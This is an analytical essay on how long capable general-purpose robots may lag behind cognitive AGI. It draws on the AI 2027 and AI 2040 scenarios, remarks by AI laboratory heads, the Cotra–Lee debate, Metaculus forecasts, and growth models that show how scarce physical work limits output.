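AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes what its writers think governments should do. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI research, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The writers put the probability of a plan like this at only 5–20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo. The scenario's dates for robots are therefore not a forecast of the lag.

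Under the agreement, AI development pauses in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of TED-AI, which can do almost all remote jobs. The economy is already growing about 85% a year by 2032–33, doubling in under 14 months, and governments cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and people live in new apartment buildings built by large numbers of robots.

These figures imply a very short lag. An economy could hardly grow by 85% a year while people still did most of the building, so robots must be doing a large share of physical work by 2032–33, before the pause begins. The lag would be short, and possibly negative, if measured from TED-AI in the mid-2030s, and it is certainly negative if measured from superintelligence in 2040, because robots arrive years earlier.

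The low employment figure is less direct evidence, since many people would stop working if they could afford to. *Buying Into the Singularity*, a podcast with two of the scenario's writers, mentions a citizens' dividend of $1 million a year that rises to $10 million by 2040. Machines would still have to do the work these people left, or output would fall.

World output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s in the scenario, an average of 70% a year, or one doubling every 16 months. A reader replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that a footnote gives the increase as "200x orders of magnitude", which is impossible. The same footnote says that the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold, so 200-fold is clearly the intended figure. The dividend is also roughly consistent with a 200-fold increase, since American output per person is now about $90,000 a year and 200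 times that is $18 million.

According to the footnote, growth would be even faster without the treaty's severe limits on AI progress and robot production. So even under those limits, the whole economy in *AI 2040* grows almost as fast as the robot zones in *AI 2027* would on their own. This suggests that the AI Futures Project has not become more pessimistic about how fast robots could multiply.

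The plan's limits on robot production depend on a political deal. In a reply to the announcement, a reader doubted that American leaders would accept the plan's premises by 2028, and argued that a government that did accept them would probably take over the AI companies. Without the deal, the plan would not limit robot production, and the faster timetable of *AI 2027* would again be the relevant one.

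### Later dates, same lag

Kokotajlo and colleagues have changed their AI forecasts several times. In July 2025 they revised their model, which pushed its median for the superhuman coder back by a year and a half. In a note added to *AI 2027* that November, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI at publication and that their median dates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman coder, for example, was 2030. The notes they added in 2025 concern AI, and the robot figures stayed the same.

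In the 2026 interview, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. The closest equivalent in *AI 2027* is the superhuman AI researcher, which OpenBrain develops by August 2027, about 16 months earlier. If every event in the scenario happened 16 months later, robot production would reach a million a month in the spring of 2030.

But a later start should shorten the lag, because ordinary robot makers would keep expanding in the meantime. If humanoid output kept doubling every nine months, it would more than triple in 16 months. Reaching 12 million a year would then require about an 18-fold increase instead of a 60-fold one. At the wartime growth rate of American fighter production, with no help from superintelligence, that would take a little under three years instead of four.

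## What the heads of AI laboratories have said

Dario Amodei has given the clearest estimate of the lag of any head of a leading AI laboratory. In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether robotics would be "quickly solved" once there was a "country of geniuses in a data center", Amodei's phrase for millions of copies of powerful AI. Amodei said that AI would revolutionise robotics, but added, "maybe tack on another year or two". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have mostly given calendar dates for robots rather than estimates of the lag after AGI.

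### Amodei's "another year or two"

Patel expected a quick solution. He reasoned that people can learn to teleoperate existing robots, so an AI that learned as people do should be able to control them immediately. Amodei replied that human-like learning was only one way for models to gain this ability. Developers could instead train a model on many video games, simulated robots or computer screens, and the skill might carry over to real machines. Or a model might work out how to use an unfamiliar robot from the information available to it. Once models have these skills, he expects them to be able to control robots and to be much better than people at designing them.

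He then asked, without prompting from Patel, whether the robotics industry would earn trillions of dollars. He thought it would, after the same "extremely fast, but not infinitely fast" adoption he expects for AI in general. He gave the estimate of a year or two straight after this, so it seems to include both the capability lag and some of the deployment lag. He did not say how much of it belongs to each.

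It is also unclear when the year or two begins. Powerful AI is more advanced than cognitive AGI, so the lag from cognitive AGI would be longer. Amodei's forecast also depends on models first having the necessary skills, and the year or two might begin only then. "Another" could also mean a year or two after AI has spread through the economy. Earlier in the interview, he said he suspected that AI revenue would reach the trillions before 2030. If the geniuses arrived in 2028 and revenue reached that level in 2030, robotics would follow in 2031 or 2032, three or four years after the geniuses.

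In January 2026, at a discussion in Davos that the World Economic Forum released as a podcast, Amodei said AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, or a little longer. On the simplest reading, adding a lag of one or two years puts the robotics revolution earlier, between early 2028 and early 2030.

It is unclear what he means by a revolution, but he does not seem to expect an industrial explosion to follow immediately. He told Patel that AI might raise economic growth to 10–20% a year, which would double the economy every four to seven years, compared with about one year for the robot economy in *AI 2027*.

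### Hassabis's breakthrough in 2027

Hassabis has predicted a "breakthrough moment" in robotics several times, always for about 2027. In November 2025 he said it would come in the next couple of years, according to Semafor's *DeepMind deepens push into robotics* (2025). In a January 2026 interview with Bloomberg he gave 18 months to two years, according to a summary on the website Stellar Moments. He wanted more robust algorithms that needed less data, and said that artificial training data was much harder to generate for the physical world than for the digital one. Asked the same month what the story of AI would be in the year ahead, he said that robotics still needed more research but should have its breakthrough moments within "18 months or so", according to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026).

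Hassabis's date for AGI has moved much more. In April 2025 he expected it in five to ten years, according to ICAI's *Humanoid Robots and AGI*. In April 2026 he thought AGI was very likely within five years, in June he said three to five years, and in October two to three, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

Compared with a robotics breakthrough in 2027, Hassabis's April 2025 forecast puts AGI three to eight years later, and his October 2026 forecast puts it one to two years later, so both lags are negative. But he has not claimed that robots will do most manual work before AI can do most office work. A breakthrough moment is a much lower standard than AGI, and it corresponds to none of the three end points used for the lag.

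It is also hard to say whether a breakthrough has happened. In July 2026 Google DeepMind introduced a set of robot models that can get a humanoid to cross a room and tidy up, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. One of the models can be adapted to a new robot body with fewer than 200 examples and a few hours of training. Hassabis could reasonably call that a breakthrough, a year early, but a sceptic could point out that the robots are still slow.

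When the moderator at Davos asked whether AI systems would soon be able to improve themselves without human help, Hassabis said he counts "physical AI, robotics working" as part of AGI, and that having hardware in the loop might limit how fast such systems could improve. If AGI includes working robots, the lag after AGI is zero by definition. His October forecast would then require robots to work by late 2029, before the earliest date at which Brooks expects dexterous hands to be generally available.

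However, Hassabis may have been using a narrower definition by then. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he described AGI in October as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. If that definition excludes robotics, we can't use his forecast to estimate when capable general-purpose robots will arrive.

Google DeepMind's robotics chief gave a longer figure in 2021, saying robotics was ten years behind the rest of AI, partly because data was so hard to gather. Semafor cites this as background to Hassabis's plans. His remark compares the progress of two research fields, so it is not a forecast of the lag. If the gap had stayed at ten years, robots would reach the equivalent of AGI a decade after AGI. But general models learned to control robots fairly well in 2026, so the gap has probably narrowed.

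### Altman's robots that build robots

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that agents able to do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, that systems able to find novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do real-world tasks "may" follow in 2027. He gave no reason for choosing 2027 and didn't mention AGI. Robots were already picking goods in warehouses, so he presumably meant a wider range of tasks, but he didn't say how wide.

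Later in the essay, Altman describes something closer to the industrial explosion. He imagines that people make the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", and that the robots then run the whole supply chain, from mines and trucks to factories, and build more robots, chip plants and data centres. He says robots that can build other robots "aren't that far off".

If manufacturers make about 54,000 humanoids in 2026 and output keeps doubling every nine months, the total will pass a million in around 2029. That would probably be too few to run the whole supply chain, so the robots would have to start with part of it and expand from there. Even if each robot did the work of six people, as Forethought assumes, a million robots would replace only six million workers, and Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions.

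Altman returned to the idea in October 2026, sixteen months after the essay. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reports that he called self-replicating data centres "within grasp" and said OpenAI would use its robots to build data centres. He still gave no date for self-replicating data centres. They would be close to self-sufficient AI, which would also have to make its own chips and power supply.

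OpenAI's own statements would imply a very short lag. When the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If AGI arrived then and Altman's robots arrive in 2027, the lag is between four and 16 months. But few people outside the company would date AGI to that release. Information Age quotes a group that tested Astra as saying it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and AI still falls short of the remote-worker standard.

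In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman agrees that AGI means AI that outperforms humans at most economically viable work, but warns against getting "too hung up" on exactly when it arrives, the point from which the lag would be measured. That definition of AGI, like the one in OpenAI's charter, could include manual work.

### Which statements give a lag

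| Speaker | Date | Starting point | End point | Figure | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | February 2026 | "Country of geniuses", or possibly AI's spread through the economy | AI revolutionises robotics, perhaps with trillions in revenue | 1–2 years | AI will design and control robots better; adoption is fast but not instant |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | AGI that includes working robots | The same event | Zero by definition | None |
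| Hassabis | November 2025 to January 2026 | Date of the statement | "Breakthrough moment" in robotics | 18 months to 2 years | Algorithms and data still need work |
| Altman | June 2025 | Date of the statement | Robots do real-world tasks | 2027, "may" | None |
| Altman | June 2025 | A million humanoids built by people | Robots run the supply chain and build more robots | None | Robots could do the mining, driving and factory work |
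| Altman | October 2026 | Date of the statement | Self-replicating data centres | None, but "within grasp" | OpenAI plans to use robots to build data centres |

Only Amodei gives a delay counted from the arrival of very capable AI. Elon Musk, who runs an AI laboratory as well as Tesla, is even vaguer. Fortune quotes him as saying that AI and robots will make so many goods that money will stop mattering "at some point in the future".

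### Earlier forecasts that can be checked

Altman's forecast for 2026 came true and was, if anything, too cautious about cognitive work. An unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Fortune reports that he had not expected this so soon.

Amodei's record on coding is harder to judge. He told Patel that about eight or nine months earlier he had predicted that AI would write 90% of lines of code within three to six months. He says this happened at Anthropic and among many of its customers. But he calls it "a very weak criterion", and says people wrongly took him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. His robotics forecast could come true in a similarly limited way. Within two years of the geniuses' arrival, a few laboratories might have robots that could do almost any manual job, while most building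 sites still didn't use them.

In 2025 he forecast that by 2026 or 2027 a model would be able to do everything a human could, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. That forecast is still open, and when the moderator at Davos reminded him of it, he said he thought it would not turn out to be far off. If such a model comes later than he expects, robots will probably come later too, but this would not show that his estimate of the lag was wrong.

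### What laboratory heads know about robots

Laboratory heads see models before anyone else does, which is useful for predicting when AI will be able to control robots. Amodei told Patel that any advantage he has over outsiders probably comes more from what he sees inside Anthropic than from any special insight into research. His expectation that general training would carry over to robots looks more plausible now than it did in February, because Astra, which is not a specialised robot model, has since succeeded at many simulated humanoid tasks.

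According to *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (Parvez, 2026), Altman thinks creating a robot's "brain" is more difficult than building the robot. If Altman is right, AI laboratories are well placed to judge most of the lag. Kokotajlo thinks building the robots will be harder, at least once superintelligence exists, because he expects it to learn to control robots faster than factories can make them.

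The laboratories have commercial reasons to be optimistic. Koetsier (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Making A Humanoid Robot* that OpenAI is developing a humanoid and that Altman says everyone should have one. Google DeepMind has hired a former chief technology officer of Boston Dynamics and supplies AI for that company's humanoid, a partnership Boston Dynamics describes in *Trends in Robotics*. Anthropic has less to gain from robot sales, but it benefits if investors believe that its models will soon transform physical industries. But Amodei and Hassabis both said at Davos that they would prefer AI to progress more slowly than they expect, which someone trying only to attract investment would not say.

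A more serious weakness is that their experience of rapid growth comes from software. Amodei supports his view of adoption with Anthropic's revenue, which grew about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $9–10 billion in 2025. The delays he describes are legal reviews, security permissions and old programs that need rewriting. A software company can serve ten times as many customers if it has enough computers, but a robot maker also needs ten times as many robots. Even American synthetic rubber production in the Second World War, the fastest case in Denain and Rivière's comparison, grew less than fivefold a year.

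To earn even the first of Amodei's trillions of dollars by selling robots at $20,000 each, manufacturers would have to sell 50 million a year, five times the most that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for humanoids by the end of 2030. If they instead rented the robots out and each earned Forethought's figure of $240,000 a year, a little over four million would be enough. If humanoid production rose smoothly from 200,000 to ten million a year in the three years after robots became capable, factories would have built about two million robots after two years and four million after about two and a half. Robotics revenue could therefore reach $1 trillion only slightly later than Amodei's upper figure, but only if the robots were capable as soon as the geniuses arrived and competition had not yet pushed down the rent.

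## Forecasts from independent researchers and forecasting platforms

In a 2026 conversation, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee each forecast when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning that it could keep growing its own population if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

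In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and that she considers it more likely than not by early 2036. Her probability at 20 years must therefore be at least five times Lee's. Both forecasts are personal judgments rather than results from a quantitative model.

### Brains, bodies and the last one percent

Cotra and Lee disagree less about AI itself than these figures suggest. Lee had written on Twitter that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years, but he doubted that it would have enough bodies to operate.

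Cotra suspects that humanoids are not very useful today mainly because their software is poor, which she thinks was also true of self-driving cars. If she is right, many robots would be available to run good software once it exists, since factories already make humanoids by the thousand and output is growing. Lee thinks the hardware falls well short of the human body in dexterity, durability and ease of repair.

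Evidence from 2026 supports each view on a different point. General AI models learned to control robots faster than most roboticists expected, as Cotra's view would predict. But some humanoids still have to rest for ten minutes after a few minutes of lifting, a limitation that better software alone won't fix.

Lee gives another reason for a late date. For most tasks, he says, a simpler machine is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid and can do 90% of the job if somebody carries the parts to it. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a person's work with such machines, hire people for the rest and expand the whole system. That economy could be enormously productive and still fail the test of self-sufficiency, because it would stop without the people.

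Lee's 50-year figure is therefore compatible with a much shorter capability lag. The capability milestone is set at just over half of physical work, so if specialised machines took over 95% of most manual jobs, they would pass it long before anyone automated the last few percent.

### Tacit knowledge and the incentive to automate it

Lee's thought experiment about a vanished semiconductor industry concerns knowledge that nobody has written down. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know, for instance, which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Cotra answers that companies could train AI on the tasks that require this knowledge, because automating them would be profitable, or that AI could become a good enough learner to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

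Lee questioned whether a chip factory without staff would pay. It would save some salaries, but he saw no reason why it would run dramatically faster. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, replied that a shortage of trained people seems to be a serious obstacle to building chip factories in America. Cotra added that AI companies are already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of their chips, and that TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects in a year or two. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but he suspected that existing ones have already automated most routine tasks and that the scarce resource is expertise that is hard to transfer.

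If hard-won expertise limits chip production, that expertise will be difficult to teach to an AI. But an AI that acquired it would be worth far more than the salaries it saved, because a company could copy the AI to every new factory.

Collier raised the harder problem of automating the supply chain for chip factories. AI production relies on thousands of components and raw materials, and the reward for automating production of many of them may be small. Cotra replied that nobody will have to automate each one deliberately. Programmers once wrote separate software for arithmetic and chess, but coding, conversation and essay writing all became possible at about the same time, when companies trained models on a very broad range of text. She expects the same in physical work, with general-purpose robots taking over tasks that were never automated with specialised machines.

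Her analogy seems more plausible after the results of 2026, in which one general model could play a toy piano, use an abacus and fit a part onto a moving cart. The analogy doesn't yet extend to doing laundry, washing dishes or fitting parts together tightly, and the obscure jobs at the far end of a supply chain may be more like those tasks than like using an abacus.

### Routes that bypass robots

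Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient without robots of the kind people now imagine. Superintelligent systems in a data centre might direct people and machines in biology laboratories to create something small, partly biological and able to copy itself. She says it is hard to justify giving this a very low probability. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably work something out, but he thinks this might require an entirely different kind of technology and take decades to develop. They disagree here about how quickly an intelligence far above the best humans could invent things.

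If self-replicating microscopic machines came first, AI could be self-sufficient before any robot could install a kitchen. Cotra's ten-year figure therefore can't be used as a forecast for general-purpose robots.

### Which of Lee's figures is a lag

Lee's 50-year estimate starts in 2026, so it includes the years before cognitive AGI arrives. It also ends at an unusually demanding milestone, when machines do every necessary job in every mine, power station and factory. Subtracting an AGI date from his median wouldn't isolate the lag, for the reason given earlier about median dates.

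Another of his answers comes much closer. He thinks AI could run a whole society by directing unskilled people through earpieces "a decade or longer" before robots could cost-effectively do everything people do. He meant this only as a theoretical possibility and hopes people would refuse to live that way.

Lee's estimate is relevant here because it measures the time from an AI ability to a robot ability. An AI that could plan and supervise work in every industry would be at least roughly equivalent to cognitive AGI. Lee then requires robots to match people at all physical work at a competitive cost, which combines the capability and cost-parity milestones. His answer amounts to a lag of at least ten years to a very strict milestone. The lag until robots can do just over half of physical work could be much shorter.

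It is also consistent with his other statements. He wouldn't be surprised if AI had sufficient cognitive ability within ten years, but he finds self-sufficiency implausible in less than 20 years. If AI gained that ability that early, the gap would again be about ten years or more.

Cotra gives no date for cognitive AGI in the conversation. But AI hadn't met the remote-worker standard when she made her forecast, so if self-sufficient AI arrives by early 2036, it will have lagged cognitive AGI by less than ten years. Lee's main evidence is the slow spread of pavement robots and driverless taxis, which engineers developed without AGI. Cotra's forecast depends on AI improving enough to make those precedents misleading. Lee's experience is a good reason to distrust robotics companies' schedules, but it is weak evidence of how fast engineering would go with millions of AI engineers.

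### Epoch and Metaculus' robotics questions

Alongside their April 2026 study of robot production, Denain and Rivière announced a series of ten robotics questions on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts submitted by the public. The table gives the forecasts that Metaculus displayed for eight of the questions on 5 December 2026.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When will general-purpose robots manage to build a small house unaided? | August 2032 | 16 |
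| Will an organisation or state launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
| Will a country's armed forces deploy 5,000 quadrupeds in an active conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |
| Will Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in one year before 2031? | 25% | 53 |
| How many robotics companies will reach a valuation of over $100 billion before 2032? | 4.5 | 15 |
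| What share of high-precision reducers will Chinese companies ship by the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 |
| What is the most drone deliveries anyone will count in a year before 2031? | 500 million | 12 |
| How many criteria for wide use of robots in American homes will be met before 2033? | 3.8 | 18 |

The house question is the most useful for estimating the capability lag, because building a house combines lifting, measuring, fastening and wiring on a site that changes every day. On a related Metaculus question about robots working without human help, *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, 19 forecasters gave August 2030 as of June 2026. Both dates are ambitious, given that in February 2026 robots could not assemble IKEA furniture unaided, and Epoch's reviewers found no attempt by a robot to connect the cables inside a PC case.

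The $500 billion question is relevant to manufacturing because Denain and Rivière assume that a sudden jump in demand would remove money as a constraint, and a project of that size would largely do so. At $20,000 each, $500 billion would buy 25 million humanoids. But most of the non-military questions have only 11 to 31 forecasters, so one or two confident people can move the result.

In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the probability at 45% that a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs under $20,000 would be commercially available before 2030. By July 2026, the probability had risen to 74%, with 112 forecasters. The median forecast for a reliable, general household robot was August 2032 as of October 2025, with a range from 2029 to 2038.

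*Will 1M humanoid robots be manufactured before 2033?*, a question RemNi created on the play-money prediction market Manifold, stood at 76% in December 2025. That probability now looks too low. If annual output grows steadily from about 54,000 in 2026 to IDC's forecast of 510,000 in 2030, cumulative output will pass one million by about the end of 2030.

### No question asks for the lag

None of these questions covers how long robots will take to reach a given milestone after AGI, and neither do Metaculus' main AGI questions. There seems to be no public forecasting question directly about this lag. RemNi has a market on whether AGI will come before the millionth humanoid robot, but the result would show only which came first.

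Metaculus asks how many months will pass between "weak" AGI and superintelligence. In October 2026, the median of 357 forecasters was 28 months, with a range from about eight months to almost ten years. A question about robots could easily use the same wording with a different end point.

Without a direct forecast, the lag can be estimated from separate questions, but not reliably, because their medians come from different groups of people. In October the median was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general" AI. The forecast for building a house was August 2032, almost five years after weakly general AI and just under two years after general AI. The forecast for building a computer was August 2030, three months before general AI.

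Metaculus' criteria for general AI, as quoted by Longterm Wiki, include "general robotic capabilities" and a two-hour conversation in which expert questioners fail to identify the machine. Because the definition already requires some skill with robots, a lag measured from the date general AI arrives would leave out part of the delay. The three years between the two AGI medians don't measure the robotics lag either, because general AI also requires passing a harder conversation test.

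Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of forecasting questions about the world five years after AGI, which is close to the format needed to estimate the lag. On the share of Americans who will have jobs, 28 forecasters gave a median of 40%, compared with a little under 60% today. That suggests they expect machines to leave a lot of work to people, some of it presumably physical. This is weak evidence of a lag of more than five years, because people might also keep jobs that customers prefer a human to do, and the range runs from 18% to 56%.

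### "Within a few years at most"

In his newsletter Second Thoughts, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman claims that very capable robots will arrive "within a few years at most" of AI that can do the bulk of knowledge work. A reader asked how plausible this was, pointing out that more than a quarter of American output comes from industries that rely heavily on physical labour, so Newman's definition of AGI depended heavily on the claim.

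Newman replied that his intuition was that robot software was improving rapidly with the methods that had worked for language models, and that AI able to do most knowledge work would speed this up further. He expected "a tsunami of investment" once capable robots seemed within reach. He was unsure about hardware and called the whole argument "handwaving".

His reasons support a short lag but don't establish how many years it would last. Software has since advanced much as he expected. "A few years at most" is a reasonable guess for the capability lag if robot bodies are nearly good enough, which he felt least able to judge. It looks too short for the deployment lag, since manufacturers would need about six years after a jump in demand to build 100 million humanoids, even in the ambitious case in Denain and Rivière's study.

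### Sixteen years in *Android Dreams*

*Android Dreams* (2025) is a scenario by a writer who had worked on robots at Tesla and the start-up Dyna Robotics. In 2029, a fictional American AI laboratory called OpenBrain (a name also used in AI 2027) gives its models a lasting memory that adapts as they work. This removes the last obstacle to "human-level virtual AI", which is close to cognitive AGI. The scenario's dates for robots imply three very different lags behind it.

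| Robotics milestone | Date | Lag from 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| A robot model performs about as well as an average person at most tasks in a new setting | From 2031 | About 2 years |
| Robots that build robots set off self-reinforcing growth | 2035–2040 | 6–11 years |
| AI-controlled robots produce half of world output | 2045 | 16 years |

The two-year capability lag comes from a shortage of data. The largest collection of robot movements is less than 0.01% the size of a language model's training data. One fictional company, Waytek, collects more by having people operate robots, which works for narrow jobs such as sorting packages and folding towels. But each new job takes months of recording, and Waytek would need more than ten years and tens of billions of dollars to reach general ability this way. A humanoid robot company called Noumena does better by filming workers with a few $75 cameras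 each, but it still has to record every job before a robot can do it. OpenBrain finally succeeds with models that generate video. A model must represent how hands move to generate convincing video of them at work, and researchers find a way to turn that representation into commands for a robot.

This part of the scenario may already be out of date. Noumena's humanoids still need recordings of people doing a job before they can start it, even in the 2030s. GPT-6.2 Astra has already succeeded in most of its attempts at simulated humanoid tasks without such recordings. Real workplaces are harder than simulations, but learning from recordings, the scenario's main route to general control, no longer looks like the only one.

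Deployment is slow because robots need factories and materials, and fitting a robot into a company's operations takes as long as solving the AI problem. By 2030, Waytek has more than 100,000 robots and earns $10 billion a year. That is about $100,000 per robot, or $14 an hour if each works 20 hours a day. The hourly figure is well below an American factory wage, so it is not absurd.

AI also helps the factories less in *Android Dreams* than in AI 2027. In *Android Dreams*, superintelligence arrives after 2045, whereas in AI 2027 it arrives before mass production and manages the whole expansion. Much of the difference between a one-year lag and a 16-year lag comes from these assumptions about superintelligence and from the choice of milestone.

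The number of robots grows fast in *Android Dreams*. A post announcing the essay, reproduced in *Research Notes*, predicts that robots will outnumber humans by 2045. If there were a million humanoids at the end of 2030 and nine billion 14 years later, their number would have doubled about every 13 months. At that pace, they would pass 100 million in early 2038, roughly the number needed to do a tenth of physical work. The deployment lag would then be about nine years.

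### What the forecasters would watch

Cotra wants to see a graph of the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids that factories make. She also expected general robot software to improve noticeably within a couple of years, and said she would move her forecast for the robot route later if the software stagnated. So far, both the software and humanoid production have advanced quickly.

Lee would watch the same trends but cares most about cost and ease of repair. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest to him that he was wrong. He calls humanoids "a canary in the coal mine" because they could replace a worker outright, whereas a specialised machine usually leaves something for a person to do. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. Employers using humanoids for a growing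 share of ordinary manual work would be better evidence than shipments alone, since few of today's humanoids do manual work. If that happened, Lee thinks humanoids could take over all such work "after a decade or so".

Cotra would count specialised machines too. If her dates are right, the number of people that AI production needs should fall visibly over the next few years at companies such as TSMC and in the power industry. A fall achieved entirely with fixed arms and driverless vehicles would support her forecast, but Lee would still ask who does the last one percent of the work.

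## How the lag changes forecasts of economic growth

After cognitive AGI arrives but before there are large numbers of capable robots, an economy would have almost unlimited cognitive work but only as much physical work as people and existing machines could do. Its growth would depend on how far the extra cognitive work could make up for the shortage of physical work. Some researchers who have modelled this expect growth only slightly faster than today's, while others think the economy could expand tenfold without better robots.

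### Output when physical work is scarce

Suppose an economy makes its output, Y, from cognitive work, C, and physical work, P:

Y = [aC^ρ + (1 − a)P^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number a is the weight given to cognitive work, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If ρ is 1, the two are perfect substitutes. If ρ is a large negative number, the economy needs them in almost fixed proportions. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), instead of ρ, so a negative ρ means an elasticity below 1.

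Take a = 0.5 and ρ = −1, and start with one unit of each kind of work, which gives an output of 1. If physical work stays at 1, the formula becomes:

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ C + 0.5)

Ten times as much cognitive work raises output to 1.82 times its original level, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98 times. Even unlimited cognitive work only doubles output, because the amount of physical work stays the same. The table shows the results for other values of ρ.

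| ρ | Elasticity | Output with 10 times the cognitive work | Output with 100 times | Output with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.17 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | Unlimited |

Once ρ reaches zero, the ceiling disappears, and enough cognitive work can raise output to any level. (At exactly zero, the formula takes the form Y = C^a × P^(1 − a).)

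Any ceiling on output is proportional to the amount of physical work, P. With ρ = −1, doubling P raises the ceiling from 2 to 4. If AI-directed human labour multiplied physical work by 2.5 to 10, the range estimated earlier, the ceiling would rise to between 5 and 20. Robots also add to P, and unlike people, they can keep increasing in number. So when cognitive work is abundant and ρ is negative, the economy can grow only about as fast as total physical work.

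### What five more years of lag would do

Suppose output stays flat after cognitive AGI until robots arrive, then doubles every year. With a two-year lag, output doubles eight times in the first decade, growing 256-fold. With a seven-year lag, it doubles only three times, growing eightfold. The five extra years of lag make the economy 32 times smaller at the end of the decade, but it would still reach the 256-fold increase five years later.

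This exaggerates the effect, because the first robots would be a small addition to a large human workforce. Suppose instead that robots do a tenth as much physical work as people when the lag ends, that their work then doubles every year, and that output is proportional to total physical work. Three years later, robots do 0.8 times as much as people, so output is only 1.8 times what it would be without them. The table compares these cases with one in which output doubles every four years.

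| After robots arrive | Output after a decade, two-year lag | Output after a decade, seven-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| Output doubles every year | 256 times | 8 times |
| Robots start at a tenth of human physical work and double every year | 27 times | 1.8 times |
| Output doubles every four years | 4 times | 1.7 times |

Binder estimates that the first doubling would take four to five years, which gives a result close to the middle row. If output then doubled every year, it would grow about 23-fold with the two-year lag but would not yet have doubled with the seven-year lag.

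The example also leaves out growth during the lag. If cognitive AI alone doubled output before robots arrived, the results in the first row would be 512 and 16. A more serious omission is that growth might be faster after a long lag. After seven years, AI might have designed better robots, and companies might have more factories ready to build them. If output then doubled every six months, it would double six times in the last three years, growing 64-fold. Shortages of energy or materials could also slow the doublings, whenever they began.

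### Davidson's model: controlling a body as cognitive work

Most models of AI's effect on economic growth do not include a robotics lag. Tom Davidson's model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, was one of the first to combine AI progress and economic growth in a single simulation. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. This interval ends roughly when the robotics lag begins, so it is not an estimate of the lag.

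Davidson defined a cognitive task as any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does. A plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at the problem, planning the repair and deciding what to do "second by second", but not the purely physical part of the work. By definition, an AI that can do all cognitive tasks can control a suitable robot, so any remaining lag would come from building the robots' bodies.

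Davidson's model represents robot bodies only indirectly. It assigns machines and equipment a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can take over. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGI with no additional equipment would raise output about sixfold. His default value for ρ, the parameter that sets how easily inputs can substitute for one another, was −0.5.

In the simulations, the median doubling time for world output is about eight months in the year before AI can automate all cognitive work. At that pace, a sixfold increase, or about two and a half doublings, would take less than two years, and further growth would require more machines. Davidson warned that these growth rates were probably too high because the simulations ignored delays in deploying AI. His median date for full cognitive automation, 2043, now looks late.

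### GATE: tasks that differ only in computing

*GATE* (2025), a later model from Epoch AI, simulates how investment in computing and research leads to automation and growth. Its tasks differ only in how much computing AI needs to do them, so a lag would appear only if physical tasks happened to need the most computing. *GATE* acknowledges that the difference between manual and cognitive tasks is probably important, but leaves it out because including it would make the model harder to run, and because good data are lacking on the value of physical tasks and on how robots would turn resources into work.

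The default value of ρ is −0.65, based on estimates of between 0.45 and 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution in the whole economy. Output also depends on capital, and with capital fixed, it is by default proportional to labour raised to the power of 0.65. If half of all tasks were physical and no capital were added, unlimited AI in the other half would roughly triple output under the default settings, which let displaced workers move freely into physical tasks. If workers stayed in their present tasks, output would double.

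Users can set ρ anywhere from −5 to −0.2. If workers stayed in their current tasks, unlimited AI in half the tasks would raise output by 9% with ρ at −5 and about 9.5-fold with ρ at −0.2. The choice of ρ can therefore affect forecast growth during the lag more than anything else in the calculation.

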